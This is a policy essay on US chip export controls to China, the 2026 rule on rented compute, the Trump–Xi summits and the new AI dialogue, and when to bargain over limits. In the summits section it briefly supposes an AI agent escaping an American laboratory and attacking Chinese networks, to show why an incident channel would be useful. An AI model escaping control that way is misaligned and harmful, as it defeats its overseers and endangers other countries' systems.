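### Chip controls from 2022 to the H200

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. The Commerce Department gave a narrower reason. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes the department's rules as a response to China's purchases of chips and supercomputer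 parts that could help modernise its armed forces. Neither reason depends on an estimate of China's progress. A government that wants the largest possible lead will restrict chips however far behind its rival is.

A year later Washington tightened the rules to stop Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling China products designed to fall just below the limits, as Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* recounts. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world, but the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule and did not issue a replacement until November 2026. Meanwhile, data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent chips they could not legally buy.

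The Trump administration also reopened direct chip sales to China. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, and three months later it allowed them again. In December it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the conditions included a 25 per cent tariff and a cap on shipments to China of half the quantity shipped to American customers. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that Washington never approved sales of the Blackwell generation in between.

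Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in January 2026 that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Officials may have believed that America's lead was safe enough to let China have older chips. But Trump had recently met Xi, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang had lobbied for months, and the tariff would bring in revenue. Any of these could explain the decision even if the government had not changed its estimate of China.

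Between December 2025 and May 2026, Washington approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. Beijing then withheld permission for large-scale imports, and by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That was roughly a third of the country's total compute, which was therefore equivalent to about 2 million H100s. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong could have increased that total by about 30 per cent.

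Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to reduce its dependence on American technology, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. It may also have distrusted American hardware or hoped for better terms. The restrictions are some of the best public evidence that Chinese leaders expect a long competition, because a government that expected AI to decide the balance of power within a year or two would probably have let the chips in despite these concerns.

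Chinese companies seem to be in more of a hurry. They bought $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, before Nvidia stopped shipping them. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* also mentions a study that found numerical traces of banned Blackwell chips in leading Chinese open-weight models.

Foreign nationals also briefly lost access to Anthropic's strongest models in 2026. The suspension was not limited to Chinese users, so it is weak evidence of how officials judged China. It was probably too short to slow Chinese developers much.

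### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting chips abroad. Data centres anywhere in the world now need an American licence if they use restricted chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

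The final training run for DeepSeek's V3 took about two months on 2,048 chips and would take about five on 750 similar ones. The rule therefore leaves room for modest projects but not for the largest ones. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also treats data centres that share work as a single site, so a company cannot easily split a big training run between them.

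Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's official purpose, which is to stop foreign actors from using American computing technology to threaten US security. Like the military aim of 2022, that purpose would apply with a gap of almost any size. When the rule came out, researchers in both countries put the American lead at roughly six months, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

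American politics probably influenced the timing as much as any new estimate did. Huang had resigned the week before in a scandal involving a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diverting chips to China. Nvidia reinstated him after 11 days. The administration was already divided over chip sales, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the Situation Room earlier that month, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). In announcing the rule, the Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats this as a sign of the split, and notes that Commerce had previously advised that export controls did not cover renting computing power.

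The same rule removed a Biden-era control on exporting the trained parameters of advanced models. A government mainly worried about China obtaining its best models would be unlikely to drop that control, although nobody had ever enforced it.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that chips rented abroad supply 24 per cent of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another 22 per cent. If China's compute doubles every year, it would take about five months to recover from losing all the rented chips at once, and about eleven months if it lost the smuggled ones too. The delay could be longer, because renting and smuggling have also contributed to the growth. It could be much shorter if officials grant many licences or developers find ways to train with less compute.

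There is little evidence yet of what the rule has achieved. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China". A day after it took effect, a Dubai company that supplies data centres to Alibaba gave up a deposit to cancel a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence or drop those customers. Some in the industry expect smaller operators to smuggle their chips into China instead. Only eight American export-control officers were checking for such smuggling worldwide in 2025, though the number should reach 20 by the end of 2026.

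The rule exempts systems that recommend videos or products, but Alibaba and ByteDance, which run such systems, also build advanced models. American officials reviewing licence applications therefore have to judge how a customer will use general-purpose chips.

### Do controls buy time or speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Huang told Congress in December 2026 that a complete ban on chip sales would push China to build up its own chip industry. He argued that limited sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had rejected this argument in January. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that China is "determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another", so sales only help it during the many years this will take. Each man's company stands to gain if his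 view prevails.

Beijing's refusal of the H200 supports Amodei, because the Chinese government turned down the dependence that Huang hoped to create. But Washington had been restricting chips for more than three years when it offered the H200, and Beijing may have decided to do without American chips because it had learned that Washington could cut them off. The refusal therefore shows that sales can no longer easily create dependence, but not whether they could have in 2022.

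Production figures suggest that export controls have delayed China's progress so far. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. A drop from 4 to 1 per cent would not necessarily mean that Huawei was producing less, since its output could stay the same while Nvidia's quadrupled. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, argues that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

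In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, the Chinese telecom analyst Xiang Ligang acknowledges that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time" and that China still lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips. But other analysts in the article think Huawei's chips are often good enough to run existing models, and they expect a long halt in H200 shipments to speed up the switch to domestic chips. China's largest chipmaker has increased its total capacity by about 10 per cent in a year, but that includes all kinds of chips, most of them far simpler than those used for AI.

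Export controls can delay China's largest training runs while strengthening its push for self-sufficiency. Whether this helps Washington depends on when the important AI advances come. If they come by 2028, a delay of a year or two could matter more than anything Huawei might achieve in the 2030s. But if they take until 2040, Washington may have given up sales and influence for a temporary lead.

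Scarcity has also changed what Chinese developers work on. The Bank of Finland's research institute reports that restrictions pushed them towards other kinds of innovation (BOFIT, 2026). *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes how open models that need less compute are spreading through Chinese factories and producing data that foreign rivals lack. It concludes that even a successful limit on training may not prevent China from gaining an advantage in industrial AI.

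### The summits and the new dialogue

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The first two meetings produced trade initiatives, and after the September one the White House also announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what would count as an incident or what each government would have to tell the other.

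The two governments described the agreement differently. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and named the dialogue after it. Three days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called it the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". He also wanted the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The disagreement over the name matters little, but the one over the UN would matter if the talks moved on to binding limits, because the two governments would have to decide who should enforce them.

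Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, has suggested a more practical agenda. In September he mentioned protocols for dealing with AI agents that nobody can control and for keeping cyber and biological weapons from terrorists and other groups. On 10 November he said he expected the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

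An incident channel could help when one government mistakes an accident for a deliberate attack. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks, Washington could tell Beijing that it was an accident. Beijing would be more likely to believe this if the two governments had already agreed what evidence to provide. The channel would not show either government how advanced the other's unreleased models are. Because it limits neither side's progress, a government could want it whether it thought it was ahead or behind.

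The Shenzhen meeting took place on 19 November, the day the rule on rented chips took effect. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xinhua's wording describes a proposal by Xi and doesn't mention military decisions. Rediff (2026) includes both accounts.

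No written statement from the talks contains the understanding, VOA reports. Even Bessent's version is ambiguous, because "any military decisions" covers far more than "major military actions". An AI system that chose targets for a small drone raid might break a rule about the former but not one about the latter. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House published a narrower agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. That would give commanders on both sides a reason to interpret an unwritten promise loosely.

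Washington was tightening chip controls and talking to Beijing in the same week, and Bessent had a leading part in both. He may have seen the controls as leverage in the talks or treated the two as separate matters. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), but Xi still met Trump two days later. A fourth summit was expected in December, when the United States hosts the G20 in Miami.

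### What each side has said about slowing down

Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" and opposed any attempt to "control or stifle" it, although he added that it needed careful watching. These remarks suggest that he fears finishing second more than he fears moving too fast. They do not show that he thinks China is close, because he has also promised growth and dislikes international regulation, and either could explain them.

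Opinion in Congress is more varied. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the Republican Tim Scott said that there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that losing was not an option. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to rein in the development of AI (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Both favoured keeping advanced chips from China. An American politician can support chip controls either to win a race or to make a slowdown safer.

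Amodei takes the second position. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed itself to the first step, but the other two require partners, including China for the last. Amodei's support for chip controls fits this plan because a country with a longer lead can slow down for longer without being overtaken. But because he also wants to deny China chips, Beijing may see his call for restraint as a plan to keep China behind.

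Beijing has also rejected a slowdown. This fits its reported aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, but it would also make sense if Beijing expected AI to bring mainly economic growth and worried little about losing control of it.

### When to bargain

American officials have reasons to seek limits while the United States is ahead. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that the American lead "is not irreversible". If he is right, an agreement made now would preserve more of the lead than one made after China had caught up. Access to American chips is also most valuable to Beijing while China cannot make enough of its own, so Washington has more to offer now than it may have in 2030. The H200s left in Hong Kong suggest that access to older chips, at least, is already becoming less valuable to Beijing.

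CNAS (2026) warned in June that AI was approaching the point where it could speed up its own development. CNAS used this to argue against letting Chinese developers distil American models, but it is also a reason to begin talks early. If advances that now take years start to take months, governments that have not yet agreed on how to check each other's data centres will have little time to do so.

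The argument for waiting is that the United States may soon be in a stronger position. If the November rule and the campaign against distillation work, the American lead will grow. A three-month American pause would use up half of a six-month lead but only a sixth of an 18-month lead. Washington could also offer to relax controls after China had felt their effects.

However, a longer US lead could make Beijing less willing to sign an agreement. It would be accepting a larger disadvantage and would have more reason to doubt that a much stronger United States would keep its promises. US officials could also justify waiting indefinitely, arguing that the lead will be even larger next year if the controls work, or that the United States must first recover its position if they fail. An administration that intends to negotiate from strength should decide in advance how large a lead is enough.

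Beijing's best reason to postpone limits is that an early agreement could lock in its disadvantage. Suppose that each country's best model gains 14 points a year on the same test and that China is 7 points behind. If both governments froze their models now, China would stay 7 points behind for as long as the agreement lasted. If they instead agreed on a ceiling 14 points above today's best American model, the United States would reach it in a year and China would draw level six months later. Beijing would therefore want to delay a freeze but might accept a ceiling. Washington would probably prefer the freeze, unless it expected China to overtake it.

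China could also gain from waiting if its chip industry grows, because it would then have less to fear from American controls. Inspections might also reveal how much of China's compute is smuggled or idle.

These reasons are weaker if China is unlikely to catch up soon, as Xiang suggested. A state that expects to stay behind gains little by waiting and shares the risk from whatever the leading state builds. If AGI is not Beijing's goal, as Chan believes, Beijing would give up less than Washington by accepting limits on the most advanced models, provided that the limits left China's factories free to use the AI they already have.
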